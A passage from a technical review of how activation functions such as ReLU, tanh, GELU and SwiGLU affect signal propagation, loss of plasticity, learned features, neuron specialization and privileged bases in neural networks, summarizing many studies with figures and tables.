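For ReLU, p is always ½, so the variance is L. In a 200-layer network, the largest singular value is about 23, and many others are close to zero. For hard tanh, the designer can bring p as close to 1 as needed by making the signals smaller. At p = 0.995, the variance for 200 layers is about 1 and the largest singular value is about 1.6. Networks with S-shaped functions like tanh can therefore come close to isometry, but only by keeping most neurons in the linear part of the curve. With normally distributed weights, the variance is L/p, which grows with depth even when p is near 1.

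Pennington and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 200-layer networks, all starting at χ = 1 and each with its own tuned learning rate. Orthogonal tanh networks with a weight variance of 1.05 learned several orders of magnitude faster than ReLU networks with each of four optimizers. Networks learned fastest and reached the highest accuracy when they started with a small but nonzero q* rather than with perfect isometry. This starting point also preserved isometry better later in training.

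ReLU networks cannot reach isometry when their weights are drawn independently at random or form a random orthogonal matrix. Burkholz and Dubatovka avoid this by initializing neurons in mirrored pairs, like the four-neuron layer that lost no information. Each pair carries its whole signal as the difference between two activations. If the underlying weights are orthogonal, the initial network is exactly linear in these signals and has perfect isometry. Training can then change the weights in each pair independently and make the network non-linear. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, with up to ten hidden layers, these networks consistently outperformed networks with He initialization.

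### Finite width and dropout

In layers of finite width, the growth factor, by which each layer multiplies the squared distance between two inputs, varies randomly. If it is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, the average squared distance over many networks stays constant. But a typical network has about equal numbers of each factor, so its squared distance shrinks by a quarter every two layers. Caesar calculated that a typical tanh network with σ_b² = 0.05 needs a weight variance about 8/N above the mean-field boundary to preserve the distance. The variance that preserves the average is slightly below the boundary, which helps explain why calculations of averages had disagreed with simulations of single networks.

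The correction makes gradients shrink less in narrow, deep networks. At a width of 64, the median squared gradient falls to 8% of its original value over 96 layers on the mean-field boundary, but only to 83% on the corrected one. The effect on training was smaller. Caesar trained 96-layer networks of this width on MNIST, 100 for each method, without residual connections or normalization. ReLU with He initialization reached 49% accuracy, tanh with a weight variance of 1 reached 71%, and tanh on the corrected boundary reached 90%. Tanh on the uncorrected boundary, with the same target signal size, reached 89%, so most of the gain came from the size of the signal and the scaling of the first layer.

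Dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, removes the boundary. If the same input passes through a network twice with different random zeros, the two signals no longer match, so their similarity can't settle at 1. In *Dropout Universality*, Fernandez Sarmiento (2026) calculated how far information about similarity then travels. Near the old boundary, this characteristic depth scales as h^(−1/2) for smooth functions such as tanh and as h^(−1/3) for functions with a corner, such as ReLU, where h is the similarity that two identical signals lose in one layer of dropout. Reducing h a hundredfold therefore extends the depth tenfold for tanh but only 4.6-fold for ReLU. Similar signals converge faster with ReLU than with smooth functions because two nearly identical pre-activations can fall on opposite sides of ReLU's corner.

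According to the calculation, it is better to concentrate dropout in a few layers. A separate argument for choosing the earliest layers is that dropout there affects the most later layers. In six-layer CIFAR-10 networks, applying dropout only to the first two layers reduced final test loss by 23% with ReLU and 30% with GELU, compared with spreading the same average amount evenly across the layers.

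### Dead neurons and the loss of plasticity

Good initial weights don't guarantee that a network will keep learning. As the data change, more ReLU neurons can die, meaning they output zero for every training input. Researchers call a network's declining ability to learn new tasks "loss of plasticity", which is distinct from forgetting old tasks.

Lillo and Cheney (2025), in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, compared activation functions. When a four-layer convolutional network trained on 100 image classes together, nine functions, including ReLU, GELU and SiLU, reached between 71.4% and 73.7% accuracy, while tanh reached 66.5% and sigmoid 58.8%. When the classes arrived in groups, accuracy across all the functions ranged from 20.9% for GELU to 33.0% for a leaky ReLU with a randomized slope, though these scores also reflect forgetting of earlier classes.

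Their sequences of tasks measure new learning more directly. In the random-label tests, the images stay the same but get new random labels for each task, which the network has to memorize. Permuted MNIST rearranges the pixels for each task, and in each Continual ImageNet task the network has to distinguish two new classes of photographs. The table gives the average accuracy during training, in percent.

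| Function | Permuted MNIST | Random-label MNIST | Random-label CIFAR | Continual ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 78.9 | 20.0 | 25.8 | 73.7 |
| Leaky ReLU | 84.1 | 91.5 | 98.3 | 85.3 |
| Sigmoid | 77.0 | 79.6 | 52.2 | 63.9 |
| Tanh | 70.3 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 71.0 |
| GELU | 79.0 | 38.8 | 42.9 | 75.5 |
| SiLU | 83.4 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 82.6 |
| SwiGLU | 77.7 | 31.2 | 83.1 | 63.6 |

The best functions had slopes of about 0.6 to 0.9 for negative inputs, far above leaky ReLU's common setting of 0.01. About 45% of neurons were inactive with slopes near zero, while few were inactive with slopes close to 1, but training became unstable. SwiGLU's poor results come from small networks and do not show how it behaves in a language model, where the scaling of its two multiplied signals also matters.

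Lillo and Cheney also trained one network to control four simulated robots in turn, three times over. A smoothed leaky ReLU with a randomized slope scored highest, at 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sigmoid came second at 0.33, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap. The ranking from image tasks therefore does not fully carry over to reinforcement learning.

### Why neurons switch off

*Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (Nakatsuka and Kubo, 2026) explains why changing tasks can turn neurons off. By the end of a task, a neuron's outgoing weights support the correct answers for the inputs that activate it. When the labels change, many of those answers become wrong, so training lowers the activations that support them. In a simplified model, the push on a neuron's preactivation z is proportional to the neuron's activation times the slope of its activation function at z. For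 ReLU, this product is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so the push is downward until the neuron is off and then disappears. For a leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.1 for negative z, the product there is 0.01z, which gives a small push back up.

The model predicted the direction of the push for at least 90% of neurons with most activation functions, but for only about half with leaky ReLU in later tasks. It accounted for only 13% to 60% of the push's size.

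Nakatsuka and Kubo tested the effect of slopes more directly by separating it from the effect of activations. They took a network that had lost plasticity and shifted each neuron's activation function so that its current output stayed the same but its slope came from an earlier stage of training. This left the network's predictions unchanged at that moment but raised its accuracy while learning the next task by 21 to 76 percentage points, depending on the setting. Giving the later slopes to the earlier network lowered accuracy by 6 to 68 points. This is strong evidence that small slopes cause at least part of the loss of plasticity in these networks.

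The number of dead neurons is a less reliable sign of lost plasticity. After 500 Continual ImageNet tasks at a learning rate of 0.001, 90% of the neurons in a ReLU network's last hidden layer were dead, and its accuracy was 28 points below that of a newly initialized network. At a learning rate of 0.0001, 49% were dead, but the network had lost no plasticity. On Permuted MNIST, limiting the size of the weights prevented plasticity loss even though 91% of the first hidden layer died, and restoring earlier slopes did not help. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) argues that in modern architectures, the size of a neuron's activation also often fails to reflect how much the neuron can still learn.

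Dead neurons can recover if something other than the task gradient changes their weights. Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, keep each weight matrix close to orthogonal by adding a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖², or on ‖WWᵀ − I‖² if a layer has fewer neurons than inputs. The penalty's gradient doesn't depend on the activation function's slope, so it can still change a dead neuron's weights. As training changes the weights of active neurons, the penalty rotates the weights of dead neurons to keep the two perpendicular, which can reactivate the dead neurons. In their experiments, the penalty revived dead ReLU neurons and preserved plasticity on image tasks and simple video games.

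The MaxMin activation function takes pre-activations in pairs and outputs the larger one first. Backpropagating through it only reorders the gradient's entries, so if the weight matrices are orthogonal, the gradient's norm stays the same from layer to layer. The exception is when two paired values are equal, because MaxMin isn't differentiable there. MaxMin does lose the original order of each pair, since (1, 2) and (2, 1) both give (2, 1). Sigmoid, by contrast, gives different outputs for different inputs but shrinks their gradients.

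### Residual connections and normalization

Most of the theory above describes networks without residual connections, which transformers use. A residual layer computes x + F(x). Its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of F, so gradients have a direct path back even when every activation function in F has zero slope. In *ReZero is All You Need*, Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues (2020) used x + αF(x), where α is a trainable number that starts at 0. Each layer therefore starts as the identity, which gives perfect dynamical isometry with any activation function. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with up to 10,000 layers this way.

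An ordinary residual connection has α = 1, so the signal can grow with depth. In one 32-layer ReLU network, adding such connections without normalization slowed training. Normalization layers rescale signals to a fixed mean and variance, either across the neurons in a layer (layer normalization) or across a batch of examples (batch normalization). Transformers combine residual connections with normalization, so the choice between ReLU, GELU and SiLU is much less likely to affect whether they can train at all.

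Normalization does not fully prevent loss of plasticity in long training. On Continual ImageNet, Nakatsuka and Kubo found that convolutional networks fell 17.8 points behind newly initialized ones with layer normalization and 11.0 points behind with batch normalization. Sinking pre-activations did not explain the batch-normalization result. In a small image transformer without layer normalization, resetting the output layer removed an early delay in learning but not the later loss of plasticity. They found no loss of plasticity with the body of Pythia-14m, a small language model. Rosseau and colleagues note that residual connections keep language models near isometry at the start of training, but that this effect weakens as the layers' contributions grow.

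Mean-field theory describes networks at initialization, and its predictions can be far off after training. Fernandez Sarmiento measured the average similarity between CIFAR-10 images in the last layer of a 12-layer ReLU network with very light dropout. Before training, the similarity was 0.90, and the theory predicted that it would approach 0.98 in a much deeper network. After 35 epochs, the similarity in the 12-layer network had fallen to 0.76. The theory can be used to predict whether gradients reach a neuron at the start of training, but not which feature the neuron will learn.

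## Does changing the activation function change which features are learned?

Two networks can reach the same accuracy with different features in their hidden layers, so accuracy alone can't show whether changing the activation function changed what a network learned. A better test is to train the same network on the same task with different activation functions and compare the hidden layers. *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) makes this comparison for tanh and ReLU. The tanh networks kept mainly the structure of the labels, while the ReLU networks kept more of the structure of the inputs.

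### Four clusters, two labels

The basic task has four clusters of inputs, each scattered around a randomly chosen center with a variance of 1. Clusters 1 and 2 share one label, and clusters 3 and 4 share the other. A network with one hidden layer learns to predict the label, which doesn't require telling cluster 1 from cluster 2.

Alleman and colleagues measured what the hidden layer kept by comparing tables of similarities. For a set of examples, let K_Z contain the dot product of the hidden activations for every pair of examples, after subtracting the average activation. K_X and K_Y are the same tables for the inputs and the labels. The alignment of two tables is

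C(K₁, K₂) = Tr(K₁K₂) / √(Tr(K₁K₁) Tr(K₂K₂)),

where Tr(K₁K₂) is the sum of the products of matching entries. The alignment is 1 if the tables are proportional. Target alignment is C(K_Z, K_Y), and input alignment is C(K_Z, K_X). For four equally distant cluster centers, a hidden layer that copies the input has an input alignment of 1 and a target alignment of 0.58. A hidden layer that represents only the label has the reverse.

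After training, tanh networks had higher target alignment and ReLU networks had higher input alignment. A linear classifier could read the label from either network's hidden layer. The networks differed on groupings they had not learned to predict, such as clusters 1 and 3 against clusters 2 and 4. During training, linear classifiers for these groupings improved in ReLU networks and got worse in tanh networks. The difference between clusters 1 and 2 remained in the tanh networks but became harder to detect amid the noise, much as same-class inputs drew together in the information bottleneck experiments.

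### Each example counts by its slope

The cause lies in how gradient descent changes a neuron's incoming weights w. The change is proportional to

Δw = Σᵢ εᵢ f′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ,

where xᵢ is example i, f′ is the slope of the activation function, and εᵢ is the error in the network's output for that example times the neuron's outgoing weight. Each example pulls the weights toward itself if εᵢ is positive and pushes them away if it is negative. The slope at that example sets the strength of the pull.

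In a linear network, the activation function's slope is 1 for every input. If the errors are about equal in size, the weights move only along x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄, the direction that separates the labels. The weights can move along x₁ − x₂, which separates two clusters with the same label, only if the slope differs between inputs.

Suppose a neuron has a pre-activation of 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, and that a higher activation for either would reduce the error. Let x₁ and x₂ be perpendicular with length 1, let ε be 1 for both, and ignore the other two clusters. One update then has these effects:

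| Function | Slopes at x₁ and x₂ | Pre-activations before | Pre-activations after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 and 0 | 2 and −1 | 3 and −1 | 3 | 4 |
| Tanh | 0.07 and 0.42 | 2 and −1 | 2.07 and −0.58 | 3 | 2.65 |

The ReLU neuron already responded more strongly to x₁ than to x₂, and the update widens that gap. The tanh neuron also responds strongly to x₁, but its curve is nearly flat there, so x₂ has six times as much influence on the update and the gap narrows.

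Alleman and colleagues tracked the weights during training and found that nearly all tanh neurons turned toward the direction that separates the labels. Some ReLU neurons did the same, while others came to prefer one cluster over another with the same label, depending on their random starting weights.

### A ReLU with a ceiling

Tanh differs from ReLU in two ways that could matter here: it flattens at both ends, and it is symmetric and nearly linear around zero. To test which difference matters, Alleman and colleagues clipped ReLU at 1. The resulting function, min(max(z, 0), 1), is flat at both ends but still has a corner at zero. Networks with it behaved almost identically to tanh networks. Once an example pushes a unit's pre-activation past 1, it stops changing that unit's incoming weights, and the unit's responses to other examples with the same label can catch up.

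Shifting ReLU sideways so that zero fell within its linear part made the hidden layer only modestly more label-like. Flattening at both ends therefore explains most of the difference, and the shape around zero explains a smaller part.

The result also depends on the task. When clusters with the same label sat at opposite corners of a square, so that no straight line could separate the labels, neither tanh nor ReLU networks learned hidden representations that reflected the labels. As the clusters moved toward a separable arrangement, tanh networks switched to the label structure soon after separation became possible, while ReLU networks changed gradually. Adding enough noise to the training inputs made tanh networks keep the input structure again.

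To simplify the analysis, the main experiments froze the outgoing weights at 1 or −1 and trained only the incoming ones. Training the outgoing weights too gave essentially the same results. In networks with five or ten hidden layers, the last layer was again more label-like with tanh, especially on a harder task. The same held for a small convolutional network and for ResNet-18, a standard image network with residual connections. These networks sorted CIFAR-10 and STL-10 photographs into five labels, each covering two of the original classes. The size of the difference varied across these experiments.

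A label-like hidden layer can make learning from a few examples easier when the labels stay relevant, but a later task with different labels may need the input structure that tanh networks tend to lose.

### A theory of the difference

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) derive a similar difference mathematically. They consider objects with two properties, shape and color. Subtracting a hidden layer's average response to red circles from its average response to red squares gives a shape direction for red objects, and the same subtraction for blue objects gives a second shape direction. If the two directions are parallel, their cosine similarity, α, is 1, and a linear classifier that learns shape from red objects alone tends to work on blue ones.

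Let ν be the strength of the signal that depends on the particular combination of shape and color, divided by the strength of the signal that depends on shape alone. It is νₓ for the inputs and ν_y for the target outputs. In a two-layer linear network, under the theory's assumptions, α ends training at

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)).

If the targets describe shape and color separately, ν_y is 0 and α is 1, whatever the inputs look like. Networks that use the error function, an S-shaped curve similar to tanh, as their activation approach this result when their signals stay in the nearly linear part of the curve.

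In ReLU networks with ν_y = 0, by contrast, α reaches 1 only if νₓ is at most 1. At νₓ = 2, the predicted α is about 0.47, and α approaches −1 as νₓ grows. The structure of the inputs therefore matters more with ReLU, as Alleman and colleagues had found. For leaky ReLU with a slope of ω for negative inputs, the threshold for νₓ is 1 + 4ω/(1 − ω)². This is 1.04 for the common slope of 0.01 but 9 for a slope of 0.5, where the function is much closer to linear. The calculation assumes an infinitely wide hidden layer and symmetric data, and α here describes the pre-activations.

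Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, also found that the code a wide network learns depends on its activation function. In their analysis, linear networks develop a graded, "analog" code for the task, while nonlinear networks develop either redundant or sparse codes.

These differences don't appear in every task. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) includes a network with three hidden neurons that divides a circle of points into two halves. The way the hidden layer stretched distances along the circle depended on the activation function before training but was consistent across functions afterward. The task has a two-dimensional input and a single straight boundary, which leaves less room for hidden layers to differ than a task with many clusters.

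### Why ReLU neurons serve several contexts

A ReLU neuron that prefers certain inputs can still serve more than one purpose. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) studied how ReLU networks divide their neurons between contexts. They compared them with gated deep linear networks, in which the neurons are linear and the researcher decides in advance which ones are on for each input. A gated network that copied every switch of a ReLU network would always reproduce its behavior but explain little, so they looked for one that learned in the same way with only a few pathways, or groups of neurons that switch together. The equations for such pathways are simple enough to solve.

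The first task has four examples. In two dimensions, each label occupies opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates the labels. A third dimension separates them by a gap of 2Δ, so a flat boundary works for any Δ above zero. One gated network had two pathways, one for each label, and used the gap. Another had four pathways, one for each example, and could solve the task without the gap. A ReLU network with 128 hidden neurons followed whichever gated network learned faster. This was the two-pathway network when Δ was above about √(2/3), or 0.82, and the four-pathway network when Δ was smaller. In the second case, the ReLU network learned a nonlinear boundary even though a flat one would have been enough.

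In the main task, the network is given an object and one of three contexts and has to list the object's properties, some of which apply in every context and others in only one. The ReLU network matched a gated network with four pathways, one that was always on and three that were each on in two of the three contexts. No neurons were specific to a single context. A gated network with a separate pathway for each context learned more slowly and did not match the ReLU network.

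Linear pathways learn faster when they are shared. A pathway's learning speed depends on the largest singular value of the matrix of correlations between its inputs and target outputs. Removing an input or output can't increase that value, so pathways that cover more of the data reduce the error sooner. They also produce some properties in the wrong context, and other pathways learn to cancel these errors.

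With four or five contexts, each context-dependent pathway was active in all but one of them. Pathways were still shared across contexts when a second hidden layer was added. All neurons in the first layer stayed active for every input, and the second layer contained one common pathway and others that were active in two of the three contexts. These results explain a preference of ReLU networks but do not show that tanh or GELU networks lack it, because Jarvis and colleagues did not replace ReLU with another function. They also note that the method is informative only when a few pathways are enough to match the network.

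### Neurons that serve one cluster

ReLU networks can also develop neurons that each specialize in one part of the data. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks on data in which each cluster had its own rule. In their first task, each input had 60 numbers. The first 25 indicated which of 25 clusters the input came from, and the answer depended on one of the next 25, a different one for each cluster. The last ten were irrelevant. The networks had one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons and received no cluster labels.

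Abedsoltan and colleagues called a neuron specialized if its weight vector pointed within about 26 degrees of the plane defined by one cluster's center and the direction that determines the answer for that cluster. They called a specialized neuron monosemantic if it also responded mainly to that cluster. In the table below, this means that the cluster supplied more than half of the neuron's total squared activation. ReGLU is a gated unit like SwiGLU, but with ReLU in place of SiLU. In gated units, both weight vectors had to point toward the same cluster's plane. The second task had 50 clusters in 40 dimensions, with overlapping directions. The figures are averages over three runs.

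| Function | Active neurons, 25 clusters | Specialized, % of active | Monosemantic, % of specialized | Active neurons, 50 clusters | Specialized, % of active | Monosemantic, % of specialized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7 | 65.7 | 3,332 | 22.2 | 99.5 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7 | 45.7 | 502 | 74.6 | 65.4 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3 | 95.6 | 399 | 75.3 | 99.2 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7 | 71.8 | 692 | 39.9 | 68.9 |

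A neuron is "active" here if it belongs to the smallest group that accounts for 99.9% of the hidden layer's importance to the output. ReLU networks have the lowest share of specialized neurons because they keep far more neurons active, but they have the largest number of specialized neurons. With 25 clusters, ReLU networks had about 610, GELU about 335, ReGLU about 180 and SwiGLU about 145.

With 50 clusters, almost all specialized neurons responded mainly to their own cluster when the network used ReLU or ReGLU, which have a hard zero. With GELU or SwiGLU, only about two thirds did. The same split appeared when each cluster's answer depended on three directions instead of one. This may be because a hard zero can silence a neuron completely for the other clusters. But that isn't the whole explanation, because with 25 clusters the percentage was higher for SwiGLU than for ReLU.

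Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that specialization occurs in a simplified case. Their theorem covers ReLU networks with very small random starting weights, an output layer that starts at zero, unlimited data and a particular cubic target function. Early in training, every neuron's weight vector almost surely turns toward the plane of a single cluster, which is determined by the neuron's random starting direction. With K clusters, K ln(K/η) neurons are enough to cover all of them with probability at least 1 − η. For 25 clusters and a probability of 99%, that is 196 neurons. The theorem concerns only the direction of the weights, so it does not guarantee that a neuron stays inactive for other clusters.

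The apparent conflict between these results and those of Jarvis and colleagues may arise because the tasks differ in how much the parts of the data have in common. In the context task, the same objects and many of the same properties recur, so neurons that serve several contexts learn faster. In the cluster task, each cluster has its own predictive direction, so sharing neurons across clusters helps less. This explanation is an inference from the two designs, and no experiment has varied the amount of shared structure while also swapping the activation function.

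### A bias toward simple functions

If several functions fit the training data, the architecture affects which one a network learns. The tendency to learn simpler functions is called simplicity bias. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) measured this bias before training by giving networks random weights and calculating their outputs over a grid of inputs. An output pattern was rated as complex if it contained high frequencies, required high-order polynomials to describe or was hard to compress. The three measures largely agreed.

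Random ReLU networks almost always computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. GELU and SiLU networks were nearly as simple but became slightly more complex with more layers or larger weights, while tanh, sine and Gaussian networks became much more complex. Larger weights and biases only rescale a ReLU neuron's output, but they turn a tanh neuron's gentle curve into a steep step. Residual connections and layer normalization made networks simpler, and multiplying two signals, as gated units do, made them more complex.

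The bias also affected trained networks. In one task, networks had to classify the sum of several integers from 0 to 15 by its remainder after division by 10, 7 or 4. With smaller divisors, the label changes more often as the sum grows. ReLU networks could fit all the training data in each version but generalized to new inputs only with a divisor of 10. Some networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian functions solved all three versions when the researchers tuned a constant that scaled the pre-activations. Smaller divisors required a larger constant.

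Simplicity bias can also lead a network to rely on a shortcut, an easy feature that predicts the training labels but may fail on other data. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that linear models were relatively unbiased, but that a single hidden layer of either ReLU or tanh neurons made networks rely too much on easily extracted features.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used training to find better activation functions. They defined each function by its values at about 50 points, usually between −5 and 5, and joined the points with straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the function held fixed. An outer loop then adjusted the function to improve accuracy on data the network had not trained on. Each round used new random weights and a new split of the data, so the function could not depend on one favorable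 starting point.

For image classification, the search found little to improve. When it started from ReLU, it arrived at a curve much like GELU. When it started from zero, it found wave-like functions that did about as well. Other tasks benefited more:

- When the network had to predict an image's class number as a quantity, learned functions were clearly more accurate than ReLU.
- On 16 sets of tabular data, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned functions closed the gap.
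- On addition modulo 27, a learned function that resembled a sine wave reached high accuracy about ten times faster than ReLU.

The most direct evidence about features came from networks trained on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, where either half was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph predicted the label. With one learned activation function, networks relied more on the photograph, while another led them to favor the digit.

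This shows that the choice of activation function can determine which of two features a network uses. But Teney and colleagues designed the photograph-favoring function using data in which only the photograph predicted the label, so this isn't a general way to prevent shortcuts. With enough training, the networks also went back to relying mainly on the digit. All of these experiments used simple fully connected networks.

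### Readable filters in genomics

Changing the activation function can also make a feature easier to find in a particular layer. Genomics researchers train convolutional networks to detect motifs, short DNA patterns to which proteins bind. They often inspect the first layer's filters, but a network may spread a motif over several filters and layers. In one experiment, researchers inserted 12 known motifs into artificial DNA and used the exponential function eᶻ in the first layer only. About 95% of a deep network's first-layer filters then matched an inserted motif. With most other functions, including ReLU, the filters did not recover the motifs, although the network's accuracy was similar.

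With the exponential function, 58% of the deep network's filters matched a relevant known motif on real DNA, compared with 1% with ReLU. According to the researchers, the exponential function greatly amplifies any background noise that gets through a filter, and later layers cannot easily correct it, so training favors filters that respond to a whole motif and little else. Reshaping ReLU, sigmoid and tanh to curve upward like an exponential also helped, but simply giving ReLU a steep slope of 400 did not. The networks' similar accuracy suggests that the ReLU networks also used the motifs, but in a form that was not visible in individual first-layer filters.

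### Evidence from language models

Few experiments have changed a language model's activation function and compared the resulting features. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues replaced GELU in untrained copies of GPT-2 and generated 1,000 sequences from each version. The sequences were more repetitive with ReLU and more complex with tanh or sine. This suggests that transformers inherit some of the bias of simpler networks, although training could change this bias.

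Yang and colleagues removed the activation function from trained models instead of retraining them with a different one. Their theory predicts that both ReLU-like and S-shaped functions make concept directions less parallel in a layer's activations than in its pre-activations. When they bypassed GELU in one MLP layer at a time in the image model DINOv3, shape directions became more parallel or stayed the same after every layer. In the language model Gemma 4 E2B, they measured directions for 18 bilingual concepts, such as the direction from English words to their translations. Bypassing GELU made the directions more parallel for all 18, but the accuracy of linear classifiers rose by only about one percentage point on average. These experiments show how GELU affects features a model has already learned, but a model trained without GELU could have learned different features.

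Swapping one smooth activation function for a similar one may have little effect on which features are learned. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) compared GELU and SiLU as the gate function in small transformers. On modular addition, models with either function scored 0.17 on a measure of how strongly each neuron's response concentrated on one frequency. In models that send inputs to different subnetworks, the two functions also produced nearly the same match between subnetworks and types of operation. The main difference was that one of five ordinary gated networks with SiLU failed to learn modular addition.

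GELU and ReLU differ, particularly for negative pre-activations. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that about 63% of the pre-activations in a GELU transformer were below −0.75, to the left of GELU's minimum. In that range, a stronger match between the input and a neuron's weights lowers the activation. Among twelve models trained by other developers, the one with ReLU had by far the least cancellation between opposing contributions. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of ReLU.

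Comparisons of activation functions in larger models tend to measure prediction error. *Training nGPT* (2026) compared SwiGLU with squared ReLU in language models with 4 billion to 30 billion parameters. SwiGLU's advantage grew with scale and reached 1% of the training loss. The researchers estimated that this gap could speed up pretraining by 20% to 25%, before subtracting up to 5% because SwiGLU runs more slowly. A lower loss means that one model predicts text better, but the two models could still have learned largely the same features.

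## Why do some features get their own neuron while others share one?

A linear network can produce the same output whether a feature occupies a single neuron or a direction across many neurons. Suppose a hidden layer computes W₁x and the next layer multiplies the result by W₂. Rotating the hidden layer with a matrix R can spread a feature from one neuron over hundreds. If the next layer's weights undo the rotation, the output is W₂RᵀRW₁x, which still equals W₂W₁x because RᵀR is the identity matrix.

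An activation function applied to each neuron separately breaks this symmetry. ReLU leaves the pre-activations (0, 1) unchanged. A 45-degree counterclockwise rotation turns them into (−0.71, 0.71), which ReLU changes to (0, 0.71). Reversing the rotation then gives (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 1). The pre-activations (1, 0) come back unchanged from the same steps, because their rotated version, (0.71, 0.71), has no negative entries. ReLU's effect on a vector therefore depends on the vector's direction relative to the neuron axes. A few changes still leave the network's output the same, such as swapping two neurons along with their outgoing weights.

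*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls the neurons of such a layer a privileged basis, meaning a set of directions that the architecture treats differently from all others. A transformer's MLP layers have a privileged basis, but its residual stream does not, so researchers have to search for meaningful directions there. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with single neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

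### Do representations follow the neuron axes?

*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal) found that arbitrary rotations of a trained network's representations could not be undone, unlike in a linear network. Even wide image networks that differed only in their random starting weights did not converge to the same axes, though their axes became much more similar when the networks shared a few frozen early layers. The activation function makes the neuron directions special but does not determine which feature each neuron represents.

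A stronger test is to move the privileged directions and see whether the representations move with them. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, did this with small autoencoders, which compress an image into a short vector and then reconstruct the image. Tanh normally acts on each neuron, but Bird applied it along other directions in the hidden space, so the privileged directions no longer matched single neurons. The method sweeps a cone, the "spotlight", through the plane that contains two privileged directions. At each angle, it measures the share of images whose activation vectors fall inside the cone (within about 26 degrees of its center in the main example).

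The count was low at every angle before training, but afterwards it rose and fell as the cone passed the privileged directions. Sweeps based on the ordinary neuron axes or on random directions showed no such pattern. The layer Bird measured had no activation function directly before it, so tanh could not have produced the clusters just by squashing the vectors. Training must have arranged the weights to produce them. The cone caught around 90% of the images in some planes and almost none in many others, which suggests that the vectors gathered around only some of the privileged directions.

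These results left open whether the clusters would form without any privileged directions. Bird's follow-up compared standard tanh with a version that shrinks a vector's length but keeps its direction:

f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖

Standard tanh acts on each coordinate separately, while a direction-preserving version applies tanh to the vector's length. Both turn (2, 0) into (0.96, 0). For (2, 1), standard tanh gives (0.96, 0.76), which is closer to the diagonal, while the direction-preserving version gives (0.87, 0.44), which keeps the original direction. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025) reports that autoencoders with standard tanh tended to develop separate clusters arranged around the function's privileged directions, while those with the direction-preserving version tended to keep a continuous spread. Preliminary results also linked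 the clusters to higher reconstruction error.

Both studies used small fully connected networks. They show that an activation function can cause alignment, but not how strong the effect is in a language model.

Some evidence suggests that certain axes help image classifiers with their task. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 while pushing one layer either toward or away from the axes of a reference network. For every layer, the networks pushed toward the reference axes classified more accurately than those pushed away, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. However, the measure of alignment compares whole populations of neurons as well as single ones, so pushing a layer away from the reference may have removed useful information along with the axes. The experiment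 also did not vary the activation function, so it can't show that the function is why some axes work better.

### Why separate neurons can cost less

A privileged basis does not by itself explain why a neuron would represent one feature instead of a mixture. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) proposes an explanation based on two properties of biological neurons: their activity cannot be negative, and it uses energy. ReLU networks share the first property. Training can imitate the second by penalizing large activations and weights.

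Suppose two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, each vary uniformly between −1 and 1. A neuron that computes 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ can reach −1.4, so it needs a bias of 1.4 to stay non-negative for every input. A partner neuron that computes 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂ needs the same bias. If each neuron instead represents a single factor, a bias of 1 is enough.

A neuron's energy is its average squared activation, which here equals its variance plus its squared bias. The mixed pair has a total energy of 4.59 and the separate pair 2.67, although both carry the same information. The difference comes entirely from the biases. If activations could be negative, both pairs could have biases of 0 and a total energy of 0.67, and there would be no reason to prefer separate neurons.

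Whittington and colleagues proved that the lowest-energy solution gives each neuron at most one factor if the factors are independent and have the same symmetric range, and the activations are linear in the factors and have a fixed total variance. Several neurons may still represent the same factor. A second theorem covers networks that receive only mixtures of the factors and have to predict those mixtures from the activations. The published version of this theorem was too broad, and a correction added the conditions that the activations depend linearly on the factors and that the outgoing weights have a fixed total size.

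In experiments with six factors, Whittington and colleagues found that shallow linear networks separated the factors only when they had non-negative activations and penalties on both activations and weights. The weight penalty matters because, without it, a network could shrink its activations and compensate with larger outgoing weights. A penalty that encouraged sparse activations did not have the same effect, so in these networks ReLU separated factors by preventing negative values rather than by producing zeros.

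Networks with five hidden ReLU layers also separated the factors, in every layer when the inputs were linear mixtures but only in the later layers when the inputs were cubed. The early layers had to undo the cubing before the theory applied, because it requires activations that are roughly linear in the factors.

### Range matters, not independence

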